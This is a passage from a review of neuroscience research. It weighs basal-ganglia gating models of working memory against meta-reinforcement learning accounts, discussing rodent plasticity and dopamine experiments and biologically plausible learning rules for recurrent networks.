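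Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank say their study's main limitation is that EEG cannot isolate the circuit between cortex and striatum. Traylor and colleagues have trained transformers on a version of the task, so it does not require that circuit. The experiment supports the idea that people control memory through several partly independent operations that resemble the selection of movements, but it does not show whether the striatum performs them.

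### Carrying a policy to a new task

If people learn gating policies, they should be able to reuse them. The test uses a task from *Corticostriatal Output Gating of Working Memory* (Chatham, Frank and Badre, 2014). Each trial shows a letter, a small pictorial symbol and a context cue that indicates which of the two matters. At the end, the person presses a button to indicate which side of the screen the relevant item is on.

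The order changes what working memory must do. If the cue comes first, the person can store only the relevant item, which requires an input gate. If the cue comes last, the person must store both items and then select one for output. In the brain scanner, a small area of the frontal cortex just in front of the premotor region became briefly more active when the cue came last. It also became more closely coupled with the basal ganglia, and the strength of this coupling predicted how variable a person's responses were. Chatham and Badre interpret this as what would happen if the basal ganglia opened an output gate with some randomness.

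Bhandari and Badre (2017), in *Learning and transfer of working memory gating policies*, used the same distinction to study learning. In two experiments, people carried a selective gating policy from one task context to another. The transfer depended on how events unfolded within a trial and did not require the tasks to share links between stimuli and responses. So people had learned something about when to store and when to select information, separate from which response to make.

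This supports Soni and Frank's account, which requires people to bring a general gating policy to the colour task, although they did not simulate how people acquire one. In PBWM, the policy consists of weights from particular inputs to Go and NoGo cells, so it can carry over to new material only if some of those inputs represent features that the tasks share, such as an event's position in the trial. Weights from the letter X alone would be useless in a task without that letter.

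A recurrent network trained on related tasks should transfer in much the same way, and in the meta-RL account such transfer is the main purpose of training. Bhandari and Badre's result shows that people learn reusable policies for controlling memory, but because they measured behaviour, it doesn't show where in the brain those policies are stored. The result is good evidence against theories in which people learn only to pair responses with stimuli, but neither account proposes this.

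### Silencing and stimulating cells in mice

Timed interventions test the disputed point more directly, because PBWM needs the striatum when an item arrives but not while the prefrontal cortex holds it. *Striatum-projecting prefrontal cortex neurons support working memory maintenance* (Wilhelm, Sych and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in mice that silenced these neurons at chosen moments, and concludes that the neurons help maintain the contents of working memory.

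PBWM does not predict this finding. The finding fits better with models such as Dominey and Arbib's, in which the loop sustains the memory. In a similar model by Schroll and colleagues, the basal ganglia both choose what enters memory and help maintain it. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* (2013) compares this model with PBWM and concludes that the data available then were not enough to decide between them.

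The mouse result does not clearly refute PBWM, because Wilhelm and colleagues silenced cells in the cortex, not the striatum. If those cells were part of the prefrontal store, PBWM would also predict harm from silencing them during the delay. Silencing them as an item arrived might not close the gate, since the striatum also receives signals from other parts of the cortex. Soni and Frank cite the study in support of their framework, but it is more direct evidence that the circuit helps maintain items in memory than that a gate opens briefly.

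A recurrent network could produce the same result, but the meta-RL account would have accommodated harm at any other stage equally well.

A second mouse experiment stimulated the striatal pathways instead of silencing cells. *The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia antagonistically influence cortical activity and perceptual decisions* (2024) reports that stimulating the direct pathway strengthened the cortex's representation of a stimulus during the delay, while stimulating the indirect pathway weakened it. These opposite effects fit the Go and NoGo scheme well, but the gradual change in strength fits less well. Under the simple gating equation, extra Go activity cannot make a stored item slightly stronger. It either has no effect, because the gate was already open, or replaces the item with whatever the animal currently sees.

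Averaging over trials might explain the difference, since an all-or-none gate that opens on more trials also produces a stronger average. Separating the two mechanisms would require single-trial data. An all-or-none gate should produce two clusters of trials, one with a strong signal and one with no signal, while a graded mechanism should produce one cluster that shifts.

Persistent activity in these tasks may also reflect a planned response. A mouse that knows during the delay which way it will respond can remember the response instead of the stimulus. The striatal pathways strongly influence movement, so stimulating them may have strengthened an intended action. If so, the results would add to the evidence for motor gating but would not show that the striatum gates memory.

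Silencing the thalamus would test the next link in the loop. Soni and Frank cite a 2018 study by Rikhye, Gilra and Halassa, which found that the thalamus controls switching between representations in the cortex. The gating account requires such switching, among other things, but the basal ganglia are only one of several sources of input to the thalamus, so the finding doesn't establish the striatum's role.

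### Updating that may not need the striatum

If the striatum were the only gate, severe damage to it should abolish whatever it gates. *Preserved but Less Efficient Control of Response Interference After Unilateral Lesions of the Striatum* (2018) compared 23 patients whose strokes had damaged the striatum on one side with 32 healthy people of similar age. The patients could still stop a competing response from interfering, though less efficiently. The study tested control of responses rather than memory, and the undamaged striatum on the other side may have partly compensated. Still, the gating account extends a theory of movement to memory, and one would expect a larger deficit in movement, where that theory is strongest. A distributed recurrent network would show a similar gradual decline after losing some of its units.

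Chatham and Badre accept that gating by the basal ganglia is probably not the only way the brain updates memory. Dopamine might also act directly on the prefrontal cortex, switching groups of cells between a changeable state and a stable one. In support, they cite high-resolution imaging in which the dopamine-producing midbrain still responded when memory had to be updated after people had learned the task. A model in which dopamine only trains the striatum does not require this response.

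Such a signal could not select single items, but it could clear all of working memory at once, which people can also do. The striatum may therefore be necessary only when a person has to change one item and keep the rest. The 1-2-AX task requires this, but many laboratory tests of working memory do not, so updating could survive striatal damage in those tests even if the gating account were right about selective updating.

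### Silencing one channel while several items are held

The decisive experiment would have to interfere with one striatal channel while an animal holds more than one item. Suppose a monkey or mouse remembers one of four places and one of four tones. New places and tones arrive at unpredictable times, and each replaces the old item of the same kind. The animal must then report either the place or the tone, depending on a cue. The experimenters first record from the striatum to find Go cells that fire when a new place replaces the old one but not when a new tone does. They then silence those cells briefly at different stages of the trial.

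| Moment of silencing the "place" Go cells | PBWM | Memory circulating through the loop | Recurrent network without separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a new place arrives | The animal reports the old place and still knows the tone | The new place is weak or missing, and the tone survives | Errors on both items, of no fixed kind |
| As a new tone arrives | No effect | The place fades, and the new tone enters normally | Errors on both items, of no fixed kind |
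| During the delay, with no new item | No effect | The place fades, and the tone survives | Errors on both items, of no fixed kind |

Because there are four possible places, the animal's reports can distinguish an unopened gate from forgetting. If silencing the channel keeps the new place out of memory, the animal should report the old place almost every time, or on roughly 40 of 40 trials. If the animal has lost the memory, it should guess, and report the old place on only about one trial in four, or roughly 10 of 40.

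Silencing the NoGo cells of the same channel would provide a second test, which strokes cannot because they damage both kinds of cell. If the striatum gates memory, a place the animal should ignore would then enter memory and overwrite the one it was holding, while its memory of the tone would stay intact. If silencing Go cells kept relevant places out and silencing NoGo cells let irrelevant ones in, with neither affecting memory of the tone, the striatum would be selecting what enters each store.

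A recurrent network could match those results only if training had divided it into stores that the striatum controls separately, which is what the gating account claims about the brain. The meta-RL account could still be right about how the animal came to use those stores. If silencing disturbed both items at every stage, the striatum would matter for memory without selecting what is stored. If silencing erased only the place, including during the delay, the basal ganglia would be helping to hold individual items.

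The main practical difficulty is finding the striatal cells that gate a particular item. In a post titled *Cognitive Control*, David Badre describes each corticostriatal loop as gating a separate region of frontal cortex. Two items that share a region may depend on striatal cells too intermingled for experimenters to silence one group alone, so the first attempts should use items as different as a place and a tone.

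## Does rapid learning need changes in synapses? Evidence from animals

Meta-RL differs from older theories of reward in claiming that slow learning changes synapses while fast learning relies on neural activity. Silencing striatal cells tests the gating account but hardly tests this claim. If the claim is right, preventing synapses from changing should impair an animal that is still learning how a task works, but do little harm to one that already knows. The gating account predicts much the same, but the experiment can still provide evidence against the older view that every shift in preference comes from a new change in synapses.

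### Stopping plasticity while mice learn

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) tried this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. A thirsty mouse with its head held still waited for a tone and then licked one of two spouts. On each trial, the apparatus could load each spout with a drop of water. The probabilities were 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. A loaded spout kept its drop until the mouse licked it. The side with the higher probability changed every 60 to 80 trials without any signal, so the mouse had to keep using recent results to decide where to lick.

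To measure how far past trials guided a choice, Hattori and colleagues fitted the equation

log(P(left) / P(right)) = Σ a(i) · R(i) + Σ b(i) · C(i) + c

to each session, with i running over the last five trials. R(i) is +1 if the mouse got water on the left on that trial, −1 if it got water on the right, and 0 if it got none. C(i) is +1 for a choice of left and −1 for right, and c is a constant bias. If a(1) were 1 and everything else 0, a drop on the left would raise the chance of choosing left next time from 50 to 73 per cent. As the sessions went by, the reward weights a(i) grew, and their pattern across the five trials settled down. The mice were learning how to learn from the spouts.

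Synapses need the enzyme CaMKII for lasting strengthening. Hattori and colleagues used a virus to make orbitofrontal neurons produce paAIP2, a protein that inhibits CaMKII only under blue light. It prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier strengthening in place, so the mouse keeps what it already knew. In slices of orbitofrontal cortex, stimulation made dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses, swell without the light but not with it.

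Five mice with the inhibitor then did 30 training sessions in which light shone into the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides for three seconds after every choice. Five mice from the same litters got the light and a virus without the inhibitor, and the person training the animals did not know which group each mouse was in. The two groups behaved similarly for the first five days. From the sixth day, the mice with the inhibitor chose the richer side less often and relied less on past rewards, and they were still behind in the last ten days. The groups did not differ in general engagement with the task or in bias towards one side.

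The treated mice still improved, but more slowly. The virus may have missed some cells, synapses can change in ways that do not need CaMKII, and other parts of the brain may also have been learning the task. The experiment therefore indicates that orbitofrontal plasticity contributes substantially to slow learning, but not that the orbitofrontal cortex is the only site of that learning. Cell damage is a less likely explanation for the slower improvement, because firing rates in brain slices did not change under the light. The check on firing after 30 sessions of light is weaker evidence, because it compared only one mouse of each kind.

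### Stopping plasticity in experts

For the other half of the test, Hattori and colleagues trained five more mice that carried the inhibitor, using only a decoy light over the head. They waited until each mouse had trained for at least 17 days and its use of past rewards and choices had barely varied for a week. Then they switched on the real light every other day, for ten days in all. They detected no change in how well the mice performed or in how much past rewards influenced their choices.

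A null result from five mice can exclude a large effect, though not a small one, and the older view predicts a large effect if the relevant synapses are in this area. If a mouse's preference could not change, the first reversal would leave it choosing the poorer side for the rest of the session, because the next reversal did not occur until the mouse had chosen the richer side on at least half of its last 60 trials.

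However, this inference applies only to the treated area. Hattori and colleagues point out that forms of plasticity that do not need CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases, could still have occurred. The inhibitor also acted only inside the orbitofrontal cells that produced it. Where these cells synapse onto striatal cells, the light would not have affected much of the striatal cells' machinery for strengthening the synapses. In the standard theory, dopamine acts at these synapses, so the mice could have kept learning from trial to trial by changing them.

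### Silencing the area, and what came back afterwards

Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex carried the information that fast learning needs. Hattori and colleagues imaged 14 groups of deep-layer neurons in seven mice and could decode three quantities from their activity until the next choice: the difference between the values of the two sides, their sum, and the value of the side just chosen. Values and neural signals both drift slowly over a session and can appear related for that reason alone, so the decoder had to predict the change from one trial to the next.

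To find out whether the mice used this activity, Hattori and colleagues silenced the area on about 13 per cent of trials, in six mice over 43 sessions, by exciting its inhibitory neurons with red light. The light came on half a second after the interval between trials began and stayed on until the mouse was free to choose. On those trials, past rewards lost most of their influence on the mice's choices. Each mouse fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted over days, rather than choosing more randomly. In a further experiment on four mice, the preference did not depend on which hemisphere the light had silenced. Mice that got the red light but lacked the light-sensitive protein behaved as usual.

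This is good evidence that experts need the area's activity to use what they have learned from recent trials. It is weaker evidence that the activity stores what they learned, because the influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one. For example, the running average in the simple recurrent unit described earlier, h = 0.9h + 0.1r, might stand at 0.8. If the unit's activity is the only record, silencing sets it to 0 and the next reward raises it only to 0.1. But the 0.8 could instead be the strength of a synapse in the striatum, through which orbitofrontal input x drives the choice by 0.8 × x. Silencing would then set x to 0 and remove the drive but leave the synapse unchanged, so the full drive of 0.8 would return when x returned to 1.

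The mice look more like the second case. But they would look the same if another cortical area held the record of recent rewards in its own activity, and Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help keep values stable. The light may also have failed to silence some orbitofrontal activity. The silencing experiment therefore leaves open whether the record is a pattern of activity spread over several areas or a set of synapses downstream.

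### A network made of plain units

Hattori and colleagues trained five artificial networks on the same task using meta-RL. They replaced the usual LSTM units with ordinary recurrent units, 50 for the actor and 50 for the critic, reasoning that neurons have no such elaborate gates. Each trial lasted four or five steps. The network received its last choice and the outcome only in the step right after the choice, so it had to carry this information to the next choice by recurrence alone. Its weights changed only between sessions, each of which lasted 500 trials.

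After 300 sessions, the networks followed the reversals much as trained mice do. They did this without gates, which gives some support to Wang and Kurth-Nelson's claim that meta-RL needs only recurrence. But this is an easy case, because the networks only had to remember a handful of trials.

The networks and the mice also arrived at different fast algorithms for the same problem. Because a loaded spout stays loaded, the poorer spout becomes more likely to hold water the longer the animal neglects it. If the spouts load with probabilities 0.525 and 0.175, then after three trials on the richer one, the poorer one holds water with probability 1 − 0.825⁴, or about 0.54. The networks learned to alternate and so collected this water. The mice mostly learned to favour the richer side, although their preliminary training had included about two weeks on a task that rewarded only alternation.

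The networks could not have shown whether the brain's fast learning relies on changes in synapses or in activity. Hattori and colleagues updated the weights rarely to push the networks towards using activity. They say that if the weights had changed on every trial, the networks would have learned to adapt by changing their weights. The networks therefore show that activity is sufficient for fast learning, but finding out whether mice learn this way takes experiments on mice.

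### A value that resets before any reward

Hattori's mice became better at weighing recent rewards, but a simple running average can do that too. In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, as rats learned when to disregard recent rewards.

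The rats ran through a maze with three patches, each a Y-shaped track with a reward port at the end of each arm. A port gave a reward with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. For the first week or two, these probabilities changed only between blocks of trials. Then Sun and colleagues made the ports in a patch less and less likely to give a reward as a rat went back and forth between them. The ports recovered only when the rat went to another patch. The preprint describes each step as a discount of 80 per cent, but it also gives the true depletion factor as 0.8 on a scale where 1 means no depletion, so a port probably kept 80 per cent of its probability each time. If so, a port that starts at 0.8 falls to 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41 over the next three visits, after which a fresh port at 0.5 is more likely to give a reward.

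On the first day under the new rule, the rats tended to stay in a patch until it stopped rewarding them. By the fifth to seventh day, they foraged in the best patch, made a short trip to a poorer one and went straight back, often even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. A rat that judged each patch only by its latest results would have had little reason to leave one that had just rewarded it. Sun and colleagues fitted a model of the rats' choices in which one parameter represented how much depletion the rat allowed for. It began near 1 and fell to about 0.8, the true value.

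The recordings ran for weeks and covered 70 to 500 neurons at a time. Sun and colleagues used them to decode what they call the switch value, which rises as the current patch gets worse relative to the best alternative and predicts whether the rat will leave. As the rats learned the rule, single neurons encoded value as strongly as before, but the path of the whole population's activity from trial to trial changed in two respects.

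First, the switch value now reset on the way to the new patch. It rose while a rat used up a patch, and in the late sessions it dropped sharply when the rat next returned to that patch, before the port had delivered or withheld a reward. The drop was modest early in training and clearly larger later in three of the four rats. Sun and colleagues had trained the decoder without the trials on which a rat changed patches, so the fitted model of behaviour could not have directly introduced the reset.

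The effect of a reward on the switch value also changed. In early sessions, a reward on entering a patch lowered it, as it would in any learner that follows recent results. In late sessions, the same reward raised it, as if the activity already reflected the coming depletion.

Because the reset comes before the outcome, no reward prediction error from the new visit can have caused it. This rules out the simplest kind of learner, which adjusts a stored value for each port when the port gives or withholds a reward. Changes in synapses could still explain the reset. Over several days, a rat could slowly learn through ordinary weight changes that arriving at a patch after time away is a good situation, and the decoded value would then jump on arrival without any inference in the moment.

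The evidence is also correlational. Sun and colleagues did not interfere with the medial prefrontal cortex or its synapses, and they say that they did not probe synaptic mechanisms directly. The reset might begin in the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex and merely show up where the probes were. They analysed four of the five rats in the study, excluding the fifth because it had a different training regime and the model fitted its choices poorly. The recordings add to Hattori's study by showing that slow training changes the fast procedure itself, from following recent results to applying a rule about them, as it does in the meta-RL account.

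### Rewards that work without dopamine

If the fast learning in Hattori's expert mice depended on changes in striatal synapses, a burst or dip of dopamine at the moment of the outcome should drive it. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, interfered with dopamine at that moment in mice that knew the two-step task well.

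In their version, a mouse poked its nose into a left or a right port. One of these led to an upper reward port on 80 per cent of trials and to a lower one on the rest, and the other did the reverse. In most blocks, one reward port gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. The best first choice therefore depended on which reward port was currently better, which the mouse could not observe directly. After a reward, the mice chose accordingly, repeating their first choice if it had led to the rewarded port by the usual route and tending to switch if the route was unusual. After an unrewarded trial, the route made little difference, although a missing reward was just as informative.

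The mice's choices alone could not show whether they inferred the hidden fact or kept a separate value for each reward port and planned with those values, but their dopamine responses could. When the last trial had ended with a reward at the upper port and the mouse was now at the lower one, its dopamine response was smaller than otherwise, which separate values would not produce. This agrees with Bromberg-Martin's findings in monkeys and with an earlier mouse study, *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, in which the dopamine response did not simply increase with reward size. Mice trained on two standard situations seemed to judge an in-between reward by the situation they believed they were in.

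With new groups of mice, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to excite dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region that supplies much of the forebrain's dopamine. They did so on a quarter of trials, either just after the first choice or when a sound announced whether the trial had paid. Seven mice had light-sensitive dopamine neurons and five did not. There are at least three things that extra dopamine at the outcome might do to the next first choice:

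| What the extra dopamine does | After the usual route | After the unusual route |
|---|---|---|
| Acts like a reward at the port just reached | Repeat more | Switch more |
| Strengthens the first choice, whatever followed | Repeat more | Repeat more |
| Strengthens only the poke just made | No change | No change |

Stimulating the dopamine neurons had no detectable effect on the mice's choices. The Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, was 0.048, so the data were about 21 times as probable if the stimulation did nothing as if it acted like a real reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome, in seven other mice compared with five controls, gave a factor of 0.062, so those data were about 16 times as probable if the inhibition had no effect. Yet the largest natural dopamine signals in the task came at the outcome, and real rewards changed the mice's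 choices considerably.

The light did affect behaviour. Mice with light-sensitive neurons would poke a port to receive stimulation, and stimulation just after the first choice made them more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. In the inhibition group, silencing dopamine could make mice less likely to repeat a choice in a simpler task where the outcome came straight after the choice. Stimulation at the outcome also made mice start the next trial sooner, so it affected how keenly they worked but not which side they chose.

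### Dopamine as messenger or as teacher

These results count most against the sixth simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which dopamine conveyed reward information to the prefrontal network and altering that signal shifted the network's choices while its weights stayed fixed. If the mice's prefrontal cortex had received reward information this way, an artificial dopamine burst at the outcome should have acted like a reward at the port just reached, as in the top row of the table. It did not, so this version of the theory fails for trained mice on this task.

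The experiment does not rule out the original version, however. Wang and colleagues note that any signal that reliably accompanies reward, including the taste of juice, would serve as the input. The mice heard a sound that signaled the outcome half a second before the water came. A network that had learned to rely on the sound or the water would adapt from trial to trial regardless of how the experimenters manipulated dopamine.

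In the experiment behind that simulation, the rats did respond when Stopper and colleagues changed their dopamine at the outcome. Those rats pressed a lever and the result followed, so their latest action was the choice itself, and dopamine that strengthens or weakens the latest action would change their preference. In the two-step task, the first choice comes at least 1.4 seconds before the outcome, and the latest action is the poke into the upper or lower port. The rule that dopamine acts on what the animal has just done therefore explains both results through changes in synapses, without needing dopamine as a messenger.

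The same interpretation limits what we can conclude from this experiment about the mice with blocked plasticity. Hattori's task had one step, with water directly after the lick, so dopamine could in principle have adjusted striatal synapses from trial to trial. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' one-step control shows that dopamine can change preferences in such a setting. Manipulating dopamine at the outcome in expert mice on Hattori's task would resolve the doubt. If their preferences still followed the reversals, dopamine-driven plasticity in the striatum could hardly be the cause.

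The null result may be a problem for the gating account. If the striatum has fading tags like those in Soni and Frank's version of PBWM, dopamine at the outcome should have strengthened the first choice a little, as in the middle row of the table. The estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant (P = 0.17), and a little under half the size of the effect of stimulation straight after the choice. The data therefore do not show such a tag, but they do not exclude a weak one. The Bayes factor of 0.048 does not resolve this, because it comes from a test of whether stimulation acted like a task reward.

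### A cortex trained by prediction

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues offer a model of their own in which fast learning runs on activity, as in meta-RL, and something other than dopamine trains the cortex. Their prefrontal cortex is a recurrent network that receives what the animal observes and what it last did. Its weights change so that it gets better at predicting the next observation, whether or not that observation is a reward. In simplified form, training lowers

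L = −log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

where o is an observation and a an action. A second network, without recurrence, stands for the basal ganglia. It receives the current observation together with the cortical activity, and learns values and actions from the reward prediction error by the actor-critic method.

To predict rewards well, the cortex must infer which reward port is the good one. If both ports are equally likely to be good, a network that ignores the past can only predict a reward with probability 0.5, and its average loss at each outcome is log 2, or 0.69. A network whose activity encodes the good port predicts 0.8 or 0.2 and has an average loss of 0.50. Gradient descent therefore favours weights that carry the results of earlier trials forward in the activity. In the simulations, the activity held this information even at the first choice, when it doesn't help predict what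 comes next, because it had to last until the following outcome. The basal ganglia could then learn a simple habit for each state of the cortex.

With its weights frozen, the model switched or repeated choices as the task required. A reward at one port raised the value of that port and lowered the value of the other, as in the dopamine recordings. The researchers simulated a burst of dopamine as a small change in the basal ganglia weights. A burst after the first choice made the model repeat that choice. A burst at the outcome did not affect the next first choice because, as in the mice, it strengthened poking the upper port when that port was lit, which does not affect the choice between left and right.

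At first the model learned equally from rewards and from their absence, unlike the mice. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues fixed this by giving the model's cortex the observation only on steps with a reward, and zeros on the others. In the gating account, this is an input gate that opens for rewards, though the modellers set it by hand. PBWM offers a possible mechanism, since a dopamine burst favours the Go pathway and could open the gate when a reward arrives. If so, exciting dopamine neurons on unrewarded trials should have let those outcomes into memory, and inhibiting them on rewarded trials should have kept the rewards out. Neither manipulation altered how outcomes affected choice. If the mice have such a gate, the dopamine neurons that the light reached do not seem to operate it from moment to moment. Those neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, and the neighbouring substantia nigra,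 which supplies much of the dorsal striatum, may have kept signalling as usual.

The model's division of labour resembles an earlier proposal by Gershman (2017), in which recurrent activity in the orbitofrontal cortex transforms the description of a stimulus so that a simple error-driven rule can learn from the transformed description as a Bayesian would. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues add a way for the cortex to acquire the transformation.

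Their experiment does not show that prediction trains the cortex, though. They manipulated dopamine in mice that had already trained for four to six weeks, by which time the cortex had learned what it needed. A network that had learned from reward, and then detected rewards through the senses, would also ignore a dopamine burst at the outcome. Hattori's block on plasticity does not distinguish the two accounts either, because the cortex would need changeable synapses whether it learned to predict or learned from reward.

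Training by prediction should teach the cortex any pattern that can be predicted, while training by reward should teach it only patterns that help it earn reward. Suppose that in the two-step task a background hum followed its own hidden rule, staying high for a stretch of trials and then low, with no relation to water. Only a cortex trained by prediction should learn to track the state of the hum across the gaps between sounds. Since even an untrained recurrent network would track the hum to some degree, the experiment should measure whether the tracking improves with experience.

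### Dopamine during initial training

Wang and colleagues predict that disrupting phasic dopamine during initial training will impair model-based behaviour. Testing this prediction would come closest to deciding between these teachers, but none of the three studies does so. Hattori and colleagues interfered with plasticity, not dopamine, Sun and colleagues only made recordings, and Blanco-Pozo and colleagues manipulated dopamine only after training.

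Behaviour alone would be a poor measure in such an experiment, because a mouse without a normal dopamine signal would choose badly on the prediction account too. Its basal ganglia could not learn to use the information in its cortex. The accounts differ in their predictions about the cortex itself. One could inhibit dopamine neurons at each outcome throughout training and record from prefrontal neurons to see whether their activity tracks which reward port is currently good. If it does, and the mice master the task quickly once the inhibition stops, the cortex must have learned the structure without phasic dopamine. If it does not, and the mice need the usual weeks, the reward-training account would be much more plausible. Inhibition could also reduce motivation, since dopamine at the outcome affected how soon Blanco-Pozo's mice began another trial, and a mouse that gives up early gives its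 cortex less to learn from. Comparison mice would therefore need to do the same number of trials with the same rewards.

The other prediction, that silencing the prefrontal cortex or the connected parts of the striatum removes task information from the dopamine signal, is now easier to test. In a normal mouse, a reward at the upper port reduces the dopamine response on reaching the lower port in the next trial. An experimenter could silence the cortex between the reward and the arrival at the lower port and see whether the reduction disappears. It should disappear whether the cortex is trained by prediction or by reward, since in both models the basal ganglia or the critic reads the hidden state from cortical activity. If the reduction survived, both models would need another source of task information for the dopamine neurons.

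## Can a dopamine signal train a recurrent network?

Even if experiments showed that mice need phasic dopamine to learn the structure of a task, it would be unclear how such a simple signal could train a recurrent network. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations, the actor's learning rule multiplies two factors. One is the prediction error, a single number that dopamine could plausibly broadcast to the whole network. The other measures how much a small change in a given connection would have altered the probability of the chosen action. This factor differs for each connection, so the broadcast can't supply it. The simulations calculate it by backpropagation through time.

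Dopamine has less to do in the gating account, because in PBWM it only has to act on the striatal synapses that a recent gating choice has tagged.

### Errors that travel backwards

Take a single recurrent unit, hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ, that receives an input of 1 at step 1 and nothing afterwards. Its activity is 0.5, then 0.45, then 0.405. Suppose the network acts at step 3, and that each extra unit of activity at that step would have raised the score by 1. Backpropagation through time works out how much each weight mattered:

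1. It runs the network forwards and stores the activity at every step.
2. It sets the error at step 3 to 1.
3. It works backwards. An extra unit of activity at step 2 would have added 0.9 at step 3, so the error at step 2 is 0.9. At step 1 it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
4. For each weight, it multiplies the error at each step by the signal that the weight carried into that step, and adds up the results. The input weight gets 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The recurrent weight gets 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.45 = 0.9.

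In a larger network, the error of neuron i at step t is

δᵢ(t) = gᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Uⱼᵢ · sⱼ(t + 1) · δⱼ(t + 1)

where gᵢ is the neuron's direct effect on the output at that step, Uⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and sⱼ is the slope of neuron j's response.

Several parts of this procedure have no known counterpart in the brain. The network has to store all its past states and replay them in reverse order, which *Generalising E-prop to Deep Networks* (2025) calls "wildly implausible" for a brain. Each step's error depends on the next step's error, so learning has to wait for the end of the sequence, which could be 300 steps long in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations. The errors also pass backwards through the same weights that carried the activity forwards, whereas synapses transmit mainly in one direction. A separate set of return connections would need matching strengths, a difficulty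 known as the weight transport problem. Finally, each neuron gets its own error, but reward gives individual synapses no specific instructions, as Hennequin (2017) points out in *Neural networks subtract and conquer*.

Real-time recurrent learning can, in principle, avoid the backward pass by keeping a running record of how each weight has affected the current activity. For the recurrent weight in the example, the record is p(t) = h(t − 1) + 0.9p(t − 1), which gives 0, then 0.5, then 0.9, the same answer as before. But in a network, each weight can affect every unit through the others. A plain network of 48 units has 2,304 recurrent connections, and each would need 48 such numbers, for a total of 110,592. Most of these numbers would describe a weight's effect on neurons that its synapse does not touch.

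### Training with reward alone

Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, showed that reward can train a recurrent network when backpropagation assigns the credit. Earlier modellers had mostly given their networks the correct output at each moment. Song and colleagues instead rewarded a "decision network" only for its actions, while a separate "value network" predicted the reward, providing the baseline for the error.

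In one task, the decision network had to watch noisy evidence for left or right, wait for a signal and then choose. Starting from random weights, it reached the target performance in 7,000 trials. In another version, some trials also offered a sure reward worth 0.7 of the full reward. The network took the sure reward more often when the evidence was weak, and it was more accurate when it declined it than when it wasn't offered. The network had therefore learned to act on its own confidence, which would have been hard to provide as a training target. Removing the value network made learning much less reliable, but a trained decision network worked without it.

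Units in the value network also resembled neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex during a choice between two juices. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their use of backpropagation through time makes the learning rule biologically implausible, and find it somewhat surprising that the activity still resembles recordings from animals. Their result weakens one argument for meta-RL. If networks trained by an implausible rule develop realistic activity on ordinary tasks, the realistic activity in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's networks is weak evidence about how the brain learned.

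### Learning from random disturbances

One way to estimate a neuron's share of the credit is to disturb it at random and see whether the outcome improves. Miconi (2017), in *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics*, trained recurrent networks of 200 neurons this way, with one reward at the end of each trial. Each synapse from neuron j to neuron i accumulates a trace, which the reward then turns into a weight change:

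eᵢⱼ ← eᵢⱼ + (rⱼ(t − 1) · (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ))³

ΔJᵢⱼ = η · eᵢⱼ · (R − R̄)

Here rⱼ is the output of the sending neuron, xᵢ is the excitation of the receiving neuron, x̄ᵢ is its recent average, η is the learning rate, and R − R̄ is the reward minus the expected reward. If a disturbance excites neuron i just after neuron j was active, and the trial goes better than expected, the synapse from j to i strengthens.

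Earlier rules of this type relied on a continuous reward signal because the activity following a disturbance could cancel the disturbance's effect on the sum. The cube solves this problem. Suppose a disturbance pushes a neuron 1 above its average for one step, and the neuron then sits 0.1 below its raised average for ten steps. With a steady input of 1, the simple sum is 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, so the synapse has no record of the disturbance. Cubing each term before summing gives 1 − 10 × 0.001 = 0.99.

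The networks learned to report whether two brief signals, 200 milliseconds apart, were different. The median network needed 843 trials, or 2,230 when the delay was one second. When the delay varied between 300 and 800 milliseconds, learning became unstable, and Miconi had to cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.003, which made training much longer. This is a serious weakness because natural events rarely follow a fixed schedule.

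Miconi's rule also keeps a separate expected reward for each type of trial, although, as Song and colleagues note, an animal does not know the type with certainty. Assigning credit would also be harder in larger networks. If 200 neurons vary at random and contribute equally to the outcome, each explains only half a per cent of the variation in reward. None of Miconi's tasks required the network to learn a new task with its weights fixed.

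### Traces that run forwards

Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) propose a different rule, e-prop, in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*. Each synapse keeps a trace, updated forward in time, of its effect on the neuron it contacts. The trace leaves out effects that travel through other neurons. For the single unit in the worked example, this trace equals p and gives the exact answer. For a plain network of 48 units, e-prop cuts the 110,592 numbers to 2,304, one per connection. A learning signal then converts the traces into weight changes. Bellec and colleagues report that e-prop approaches the performance of backpropagation through time, including in reinforcement learning.

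E-prop still uses a different learning signal for each neuron. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a review, therefore describes it as removing the backward pass through time without making learning fully local. Dopamine could supply the reward part of the signal, but something else would have to supply the neuron-specific part. The original rule also requires every unit to connect directly to the output, which limits it to shallow networks. *Generalising E-prop to Deep Networks* extends it to networks with several layers.

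### Gating actions learned from reward

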